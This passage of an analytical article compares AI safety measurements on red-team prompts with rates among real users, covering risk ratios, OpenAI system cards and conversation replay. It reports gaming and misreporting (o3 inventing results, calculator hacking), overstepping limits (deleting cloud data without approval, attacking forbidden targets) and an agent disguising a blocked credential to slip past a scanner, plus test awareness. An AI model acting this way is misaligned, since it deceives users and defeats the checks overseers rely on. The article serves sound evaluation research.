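| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.43 (+4.9) | 0.76 (−7.4) | 0 (−7.7) | 0.86 (−1.8) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.28 (+2.3) | 0.56 (−15.5) | 1.38 (+0.8) | 0.64 (−9.0) |
| Sexual content | 1.22 (+1.2) | 0.76 (−16.4) | 1.72 (+2.8) | 1.24 (+21.5) |
| Violence | 1.59 (+5.4) | 1.47 (+3.6) | 1.86 (+7.8) | 1.20 (+2.3) |
| Harassment | 1.22 (+5.3) | 2.20 (+38.4) | 1.11 (+2.0) | 1.13 (+7.4) |
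| Self-harm | 1.41 (+2.1) | 0.98 (−0.1) | 0.28 (−3.4) | 0.74 (−1.3) |
| Extremism | undefined (0) | about 18 (+1.9) | undefined (0) | about 6 (+3.8) |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the hard prompts in all eight categories where either model failed, but among users it did worse in only four of those eight. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard prompts in six categories, and it also did worse among users in five of those six.

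Excluding extremism, the three releases give 24 comparisons. The hard-prompt rate fell in ten of them, and in all ten the production rate fell by a smaller proportion or rose. The hard-prompt rate rose in the other 14, and in 11 of those the production rate rose by a smaller proportion or fell. Rates on the hard prompts therefore seem to change proportionally more than rates among users, both when the hard-prompt rate falls and when it rises.

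Assuming that the production rate would stay the same was often more accurate than multiplying the old rate by the proportional change on hard prompts. It gave the closer forecast in 16 of the 24 comparisons, measured by the ratio between forecast and result. Forecast errors can also build up over several releases. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful answers fell by about half on hard prompts, from 11.7% to 5.7%, but more than tripled among users, from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000.

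### A line through three points

Williams and colleagues didn't assume a constant ratio when they used the hard prompts to forecast GPT-5.4's production rates. For each category they took the three earlier models and fitted a straight line

log *q* = *α* · log *x* + *β*

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* is its production rate. Subtracting the old model's equation from the new model's removes *β* and gives

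*q*₁ / *q*₀ = (*x*₁ / *x*₀)^*α*

If the slope *α* is 1, the risk ratio is the same on hard prompts and in production, however much their baseline rates differ. If the slope is 0.5, a 75% reduction on hard prompts corresponds to a 50% reduction among users. If it is 0, results on hard prompts don't predict results in production, and if it is negative, the two rates move in opposite directions.

We calculated the slopes below from the rounded rates, and they closely reproduce the paper's forecasts. Extremism has no usable slope because none of the three models failed on its hard prompts.

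| Category | Slope | Forecast for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 0.40 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 0.16 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 53.9 | 110.2 |

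All the fitted slopes are below 1, but three points are very little evidence for a line with two unknowns. Chance errors in the hard-prompt rates also make fitted slopes flatter, so the true slopes may be steeper.

Non-violent wrongdoing had the worst forecast in the table, although its slope was the nearest to 1. GPT-5.4 never failed on the hard prompts in this category, and smoothing changed that zero to a tiny rate. The line then gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the actual figure. For sexual content, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard prompts, but because the slope was negative, the forecast was a fall from 88.7 to 53.9, while the actual rate rose to 110.2.

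Because there are so few data, we pool the categories and fit one slope to all 23 changes that involve no zeros. The slope is about 0.33, so a tenfold fall on the hard prompts goes with roughly a halving among users. A few categories with large swings largely determine this figure, and the data come from one company's models over eight months. The slope is therefore more useful for summarizing these releases than for predicting the results of others.

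### Why the two ratios differ

A release changes much more than one fine-tune does. OpenAI may alter the training data, the reward signals and the model's general abilities at the same time, and some of these changes can add harm. Suppose GPT-5.2's safety training removed 87% of hateful answers among users, as it did on the hard prompts. That would leave 5 of GPT-5.1's 38 hateful answers per 100,000. The other 12.8 per 100,000 that users received would then be new failures. To produce them, the release would need to have turned only about one harmless answer in 7,800 hateful, too few to notice on the hard prompts. New failures could also explain why disallowed sexual content became rarer on the hard prompts and more common in production.

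Another possible explanation is that much of the hate in production came from conversations that were unlike the hard prompts and in which the new training had less effect. The published rates fit either explanation. Telling them apart would require reading the conversations to see whether GPT-5.2's hateful answers came in situations that GPT-5.1 had handled well.

The production samples come from different months, so users and their conversations changed too. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates typically varied more during one model's time in production than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes between models were bigger. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of the weekly variation. They also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period and from GPT-5.2's, and no category's rate differed between the two sets by more than a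 factor of about 2.5. A shift of that size could produce a production ratio of 0.47 without any change in the model, though most categories shifted less.

False positives would pull the production ratios towards 1, but for hate they can explain only so much. The grader flagged only 11.4 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5, so its false-positive rate can't have been much higher than that if it was the same for all the models. Subtracting 11.4 from both later rates gives a ratio of 6.4/26.6, or 0.24, which is well below 0.47 but still nearly twice the ratio on the hard prompts.

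Graders make mistakes on the hard prompts as well. OpenAI traced one poor score for the later GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, although its policies allow such translations. A few dozen prompts like these could noticeably change a test ratio, because every model that translates competently would appear to fail on them.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the pattern across all three releases. If the hard prompts had mostly been GPT-5's own failures, GPT-5.1 should have looked better on them, but it looked worse in all eight categories.

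### The October 2025 update for sensitive conversations

An update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 comes closer to a single safety fine-tune. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, trained the model to respond better to users with signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It compares the new model with the August version of GPT-5, using more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area, and estimates the change in production:

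| Area | Falls short on hard conversations, old → new | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Reduction in production | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% → 8% | 0.11 | −65 points | 65% | 0.35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 0.39 | −14 points | 65% | 0.35 |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 0.06 | −47 points | about 80% | 0.20 |

The relative reduction was larger on the hard conversations in two areas and about the same as in production for self-harm.

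The announcement also reports that clinicians who rated answers to hard conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. That reduction is well below the 65% to 80% reported for production, but the two aren't directly comparable because the production figures use a different baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers they rated.

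OpenAI's test design may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the tests for mental health and emotional reliance as new and built around cases that existing models handled poorly. If many of those cases were the August model's own failures, the tests would favour any model with different weaknesses. On the addendum's two older self-harm tests, failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. These ratios of 0.53 and 0.56 represent smaller improvements than the 0.39 in the announcement, so whether the self-harm improvement in production looks similar to the improvement on tests or larger depends on which test set is used.

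The tests may also resemble the training, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in each area and used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. Users' conversations could raise problems that the guides cover less well.

False positives are another plausible cause, and they could account for the whole gap. If 27% of the August model's mental health answers that the grader flagged were acceptable, and the new model had the same number of false positives, a true ratio of 0.11 would appear as 0.35. For emotional reliance, it would be enough if about 15% of the August model's flagged answers were acceptable. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates.

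The production figures also reflect changes other than the fine-tune. OpenAI redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards. The fine-tune alone could therefore have had a smaller effect in production than the near match with the test result suggests.

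The fine-tune also affected categories outside its three targets. In the nine other categories of the addendum's hard prompts, the change ranged from 58% fewer failures, for exploitative sexual content, to 12% more, for extremism.

Whichever ratio is right, the update's absolute benefit is far smaller among users than on the hard conversations, where it removed 47 bad answers per 100. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if the August model had answered all of them badly, an 80% reduction would have removed only about 24 bad answers per 100,000 messages.

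### Flattery in an A/B test

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different users over the same period, so changes in traffic between releases do not distort the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early results from an A/B test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The test compares the fast version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

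On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. In the A/B test, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The relative reduction was slightly larger in production.

The test conversations resembled production traffic more than a typical red-team set does, and OpenAI trained the model on conversations representative of production. Both choices should bring the test and production ratios closer together. A uniform shift in the log-odds would produce a gap in the same direction as the one that remains. If the test scores are treated as rates, their odds ratio is 0.32, almost the same as the risk ratio among free users. That could easily be a coincidence, because the score measures the level of sycophancy rather than the share of sycophantic answers, and the production figures were preliminary.

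### Deception by GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI also trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't do a task. Its predecessor, o3, sometimes invented results or claimed to have finished work it hadn't done. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that couldn't be removed, some required a tool that didn't work, and some lacked information, such as an image the user had asked about.

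The company then compared the two models on four tests. It also had a monitor read their reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production:

| Setting | Deceptive answers, o3 → GPT-5 | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing image | 87% → 9% | 0.10 | −78 points |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% → 11% | 0.18 | −50 points |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% → 17% | 0.36 | −30 points |
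| Unanswerable questions that the model failed to decline | 56% → 47% | 0.84 | −9 points |
| Conversations representative of production | 4.8% → 2.1% | 0.44 | −2.7 points |

The three tests with the largest reductions closely match the three kinds of training task. The improvement was small on the unanswerable questions, which come from AbstentionBench, a public benchmark made by other researchers. One would expect this pattern if the training worked best on prompts like those it used. Production contains some situations like the training tasks and many unlike them, and the production ratio lies between the two extremes.

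An outside evaluation found a reduction closer to the production figure. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as o3, on average across 24 test environments. GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples, so the evaluators couldn't rule out that it behaves worse outside such tests. But they found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual environments.

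False alarms by the monitor could also make the improvement in production look smaller than it was. OpenAI estimated that 81% of the answers it flagged were truly deceptive. If that held for o3's conversations, about 0.9 of the 4.8 percentage points were false alarms. Subtracting 0.9 points from both models' rates lowers the ratio from 0.44 to 0.31, slightly below the ratio for coding tasks. But the 81% estimate comes from an internal collection of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and the share of flagged answers that are truly deceptive would be lower wherever deception is rarer.

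The monitor's total also combines several kinds of deception. GPT-5 did worse than o3 on one kind, leaving out sources when the system prompt required them, although in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

The measured reduction in factual errors varied widely between tests. On prompts representative of production, GPT-5's factual claims contained an error 65% less often than o3's, a ratio of 0.35. On public benchmarks that ask for long, detailed answers, GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, GPT-5's error rate without web access was 40%, compared with 46% for o3, a ratio of 0.87. Depending on the benchmark, a developer could have predicted a much larger or much smaller improvement than the one on production prompts.

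### Agents at work

Some failures appear only after a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for long periods. In one case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential into disguised fragments and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that can halt a session.

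OpenAI reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no rates for the tests or for production. It also introduced the retraining and the monitor together, so safer behaviour afterwards wouldn't show how much the retraining contributed. OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, but it notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action. Some of the original failures would therefore have disappeared on replay even without the safeguards.

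For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI has published more numbers. They compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Setting | Unwanted behaviour, Sol → Astra | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a forbidden target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% → 0% | 0 | −55.4 points |
| Working around a warning or barrier | 64% → 19% | 0.30 | −45 points |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace software, no added instructions | 18.8% → 3.4% | 0.18 | −15.4 points |
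| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% → 3.0% | 0.38 | −5.0 points |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks by OpenAI staff | 0.135% → 0.063% | 0.47 | −0.07 points |

In the workplace results, adding system prompt instructions that list the actions needing a user's approval, such as certain purchases and messages, cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's. Astra's relative improvement over Sol therefore fell from 82% to 63%. For unauthorized transactions alone, the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's rose from 0.18 to 0.58. Users get these instructions by default, so the results with them are the better guide to deployment.

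The replayed tasks are the closest of these settings to real use. They come from 54,218 past coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Each model wrote the final turn, and another model simulated the tools. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, and the approximate 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's count to Sol's is 0.31 to 0.70. That range includes the workplace ratio with instructions (0.38) but not the one without them (0.18).

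Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags in the tasks where neither model stated awareness. Less serious misbehaviour fell by a smaller proportion, from 19.5% to 13.6% of tasks, a ratio of 0.70. Flags for searching for login credentials became more common.

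## Replaying real conversations with the new model

A developer with records of past conversations can have the new model answer messages that real users sent to the old one, then count the harmful answers. This avoids most of the difficulty of carrying over an effect from test prompts to real users. We call this method replay, and OpenAI calls it deployment simulation.

### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

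1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete what followed.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Use an automated audit to search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the graders' instructions, grade every answer and calculate the rate of each kind of harm. These rates are the forecast.
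5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the rates.

Because the conversations come from users, the developer doesn't have to assume that a ratio or a difference measured on test prompts is the same for users. The conversations also contain far fewer signs that the model is being tested than most safety tests do.

If the developer replays the same 100,000 turns through both models, it can measure the effect among users directly. In the running example, the old model would give 40 harmful answers and the new one 8, for a risk ratio of 0.2 and a difference of −32 per 100,000. The developer can also compare the answers turn by turn. Suppose 34 of the 40 harmful answers disappear and 2 appear on turns that the old model handled safely. The fine-tune may have turned about 2 in 100,000 harmless answers into harmful ones, and the developer could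 check whether chance was responsible by rerunning those two turns several times.

Replaying the old model as well as the new one makes the comparison more accurate, even though the old model's real answers are already in the logs, because a replay never copies the product perfectly. Suppose the logs contain 40 harmful answers, and the replay brings out only three quarters of the harm that either model would cause in real use. The old model then gives 30 harmful answers in the replay and the new one gives 6, so the ratio is still 0.2, as in real use. Comparing the new model's 6 with the 40 in the logs would give 0.15, which overstates the reduction. The difference between the two replays, −24, understates the absolute reduction, but the developer can correct it by applying the 80% reduction from the replay to the 40 logged answers, which gives a reduction of 32.

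When OpenAI replayed the same conversations with GPT-5.5 and its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no significant change in harassment. Its published estimates for the two models are much further apart. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated from a replay that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's answers would count as harassment. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a figure of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 85% lower, but OpenAI had greatly altered its replay system between the two reports.

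The side-by-side replay found that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000, and that bad answers about mental health would fall from about 30 to 20. OpenAI used a lenient test that could flag up to one in ten unchanged categories by chance.

### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues made replay forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 20 categories of disallowed content and misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in production. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

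The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
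| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of misstated or invented tool results tripled between the two models, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The replay forecast an 85% drop in the rate of calculator hacking, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

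A release decision may only require knowing whether a harm will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues checked this for disallowed content, counting only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on the test prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, and the difference comes from two forecasts about violent wrongdoing.

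Replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on how probable the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, so a large miss can outweigh many small successes. One category, calculator hacking, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the difference in average score.

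Replay did forecast more accurately than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. OpenAI considers those 11 the most important to forecast correctly, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much. Selecting categories by how much they changed also favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them.

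### Which results the researchers registered in advance

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, along with three hypotheses: that replay would forecast better than the old rates, that it would forecast better than the Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results they would use.

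They corrected two mistakes after seeing those results. One had weakened the forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. The table gives the *p*-value at each stage, which is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if replay were no better than the alternative:

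| Version of the forecasts | Replay against the old rates | Replay against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The paper warns that the final 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation. The comparison of 92% with 54% wasn't one of the registered tests, and it relies mostly on the two retrospective studies. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay correctly predicted all four large changes in disallowed content, compared with two for the hard prompts.

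The third hypothesis held, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues also report that if they had replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, their audit would have detected the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Changed conversations and imperfect copies

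A forecast can miss because users' conversations change after the release or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate is then a product of two factors:

forecast / actual = (*A* / *B*) × (*B* / *C*)

Here *A* is GPT-5.4's rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, *B* is its rate when it replays its own, and *C* is its rate in production. The model and the replay system are the same in *A* and *B*, so *A*/*B* measures the effect of using the older conversations. *B*/*C* measures how closely the replay matches production. The two errors can cancel, so if the older conversations double the rate and the replay system halves it, the forecast will be exactly right.

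The largest errors came mainly from the replay system. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the replay system accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that they generated the replayed answers with different software from the software that serves users. They have since fixed this. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month. According to a reply in the online discussion of the paper, tools may also fail less often in a simple replay than in real use. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on the browser tool.

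This error can distort the risk ratio as well as the rates. Replaying both models cancels the replay system's bias in the ratio only if that bias multiplies both models' rates by the same factor. If the new model has learned to misuse a tool that works differently in the replay, the replay will miss more of the new model's misbehaviour than of the old one's.

For the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with production. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay system too much since making them.

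### Simulating an agent's tools

Copying the product is hardest for agents, such as models that edit code. An agent's tool calls may depend on files or websites that have since changed. A developer also can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would delete something.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 past coding sessions by OpenAI staff and gave the simulator several kinds of help: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had every kind. A rate of 50% would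 mean the judge did no better than chance. OpenAI reports a rate of 42.6% in the later test of GPT-6 Astra, which used a newer judge.

A realistic simulation may still leave out the tool failures that often lead to misbehaviour. If real tools fail in only one session in a thousand, the judge will rarely notice that the simulated tools never fail.

There is some direct evidence that replay can predict how an agent's behaviour will change. In the replay of staff coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored staff's actual use of Sol, but it doesn't give the figures.

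### Replay without access to production data

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use the public ones in WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of them. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent production data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

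In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat contains little such work. In their sample, about two thirds of the conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

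Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to only 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations, but neither ranking was compared with the four companies' production data. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

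### Why predicting rates is easier than predicting an effect

Across the 60 forecasts from production data, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so even a forecast made without data from the new model will correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, we calculated a correlation of 0.88 using the replay forecasts and 0.87 using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast.

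A risk ratio is a harder test, because dividing one model's rate by the other's removes the category's usual level. Williams and colleagues list replay rates for the old and new models at each release. We used them to calculate the replay risk ratios below, alongside the ratios on hard prompts and in production:

| Category | Release | Hard prompts | Replay | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 3.33 |
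| | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 2.71 | 1.76 | 2.19 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 2.28 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 1.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 1.72 | 0.92 | 1.24 |

Replay predicted the change in violent wrongdoing almost exactly for two releases but was badly wrong for the third. For sexual content, it predicted a change in the wrong direction every time.

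Across all 24 changes outside extremism, the replay ratio typically differed from the production ratio by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.8 for the hard prompts. Predicting no change (a ratio of 1) would also have missed by a factor of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is only 0.54 for replay and 0.59 for the hard prompts (leaving out one change where the hard-prompt rate fell to zero). Replay is therefore better mostly at predicting the size of the changes, which the hard prompts tend to exaggerate.

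Replay may measure effects better than these figures suggest. It compares both models on the same conversations, whereas the production samples come from different months. Comparing the replay ratio with the result of an A/B test of the same two models would be a fairer check.

### What still has to carry over

Replay tests the new model one answer at a time, in conversations where the old model wrote the earlier answers. It can therefore understate a real improvement. In the earlier example of ten runs of four harmful answers, a fine-tune that prevents eight of the runs has a ratio of 0.2 in real use. But 30 of the 40 harmful answers continue a run that the old model started. If the new model continues those runs just as the old one did, the replay has 2 harmful answers that start a run and 30 that continue one, a ratio of 32/40 = 0.8.

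The forecast in this example is four times too high, a larger error than using GPT-5.2's conversations caused in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in any category that OpenAI tracked. A developer can check for this problem by also grading the earlier answers and calculating a separate ratio for conversations in which none of those answers was harmful. Here, that ratio would be 2/10, or 0.2.

Users who rephrase a refused request lie outside a single-turn replay too.

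The developer must also assume that the effect in past conversations will hold in future ones. Past conversations are much closer to future ones than red-team prompts are to real use, so the choice of measure matters less. If the old model's rate would have risen from 40 to 44 harmful answers per 100,000 by the time of the release, the new model's predicted rate is 8.8 with a constant ratio of 0.2 and 12 with a constant difference of 32. Past and future conversations will differ more if the release adds new tools or attracts new uses, because the old conversations contain no examples of them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that replay works in such cases.

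When a developer can't replay some of its traffic, such as business accounts and conversations with attached files at OpenAI, it can only use the ratio measured on the traffic it can replay. This again assumes that ratios are equal within strata, and the developer may not even know the baseline for the traffic it can't replay.

Developers need other methods as well to measure very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million, so testing whether a fine-tune prevents it still requires prompts written or selected to provoke it.

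## A test of transfer for a single safety fine-tune

The published comparisons of test and production rates mix the effect of safety training with the effects of other changes, and replayed conversations don't show how users react to a new model. To learn whether one fine-tune's effect carried over, a developer can write down competing forecasts, test the models with and without the fine-tune on red-team prompts and replayed conversations, and then randomly assign real users to one of the two models. The worked example of such an experiment uses invented numbers.

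### Two models that differ only in the fine-tune

The choice of the old model can greatly change the measured effect. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots on separate groups of new users on Chai Research's platform. They had trained one chatbot on users' suggested edits to its answers, keeping only the edits that a filter rated safe. A classifier's average threat score was 29.8% for this chatbot and 40.0% for the model it started from, a ratio of 0.75. Another copy of that starting model, trained on all the suggested edits, scored 54.3%. The ratio of the first chatbot's score to that copy's is 0.55.

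The second comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of choosing safe examples, because both chatbots learned from users' edits. But the filter also left fewer edits to train on, and Fraser and colleagues point out that a model with a smaller dataset goes through fewer training steps if the other settings are the same. The developer can avoid a difference in training steps by giving the old model an equal number of extra steps on neutral text. Without those steps, the experiment measures the effect of the whole extra round of training, which may be enough for a release decision but isn't the effect of the safety examples alone.

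Both models also need the same system prompt, filters, tools and level of randomness in choosing words. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models gave slightly more harmful answers at the more random of two settings.

### What to fix in advance

The developer should choose the grader before seeing any results, because the measured effect can depend heavily on that choice. *SafeStart* (2026) studies models built from many sub-networks, called experts, and how their safety changes when a company saves computing power by using fewer experts at a time. Cutting the number from eight to two raised the rate of harmful answers by 30 percentage points according to Llama Guard 3, but by 1.5 points according to another grader. Of the 147 answers that Llama Guard newly flagged, 67 were degenerate text.

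The developer also has to define the strata using only features that exist before the model answers. If the developer sorted conversations by final length, a fine-tune that made users leave sooner would move conversations from one stratum to another.

Williams and colleagues registered a measurement window of 7 to 21 days after release for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. Waiting a week makes sense for a randomised trial too, because people may react differently to something new. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a message on Twitter that asked users to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. Users were most likely to revise or cancel the reply the first time they saw the message, and less likely each time after that.

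### A cheap check before launch

Before involving any users, the developer can test whether the effect carries over from one red-team set to another. Suppose set A has 5,000 prompts in short conversations and 5,000 in long ones, and harmful answers fall from 50% to 5% in the short conversations and from 10% to 7% in the long ones, as in the earlier example. Set B is the same size but milder, and the old model gives harmful answers in 20% of its short conversations and 8% of its long ones.

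For short conversations in set B, a constant risk ratio predicts that the rate of harmful answers will fall to 2%, and a constant odds ratio predicts 1.3%. These rates correspond to 100 and 65 harmful answers, which are far enough apart to distinguish. If the new model gives 100, the result matches the constant risk ratio and counts against the constant odds ratio. This test takes little effort, whereas a trial among users would need millions of turns to separate the two, because users' short conversations so rarely produce harmful answers.

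For long conversations, assuming a constant risk ratio, odds ratio or difference predicts a rate of 5% to 6% on set B, and assuming equal outcomes predicts 7%. Suppose the actual rate is 2%, so the risk ratio is 0.7 on set A and 0.25 on set B. Chance can't explain a gap that large with this many prompts. If the ratio changes this much between two sets of red-team prompts, the developer has no grounds for expecting either value to hold in user traffic, which differs far more from both sets than they do from each other. The next step is to read the long conversations in both sets for a feature that explains the gap, such as role-play, then split the stratum by that feature and test again on fresh prompts.

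Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the same red-teamers may have written both sets, and even the milder baseline of 20% is 1,600 times the users' rate for short conversations.

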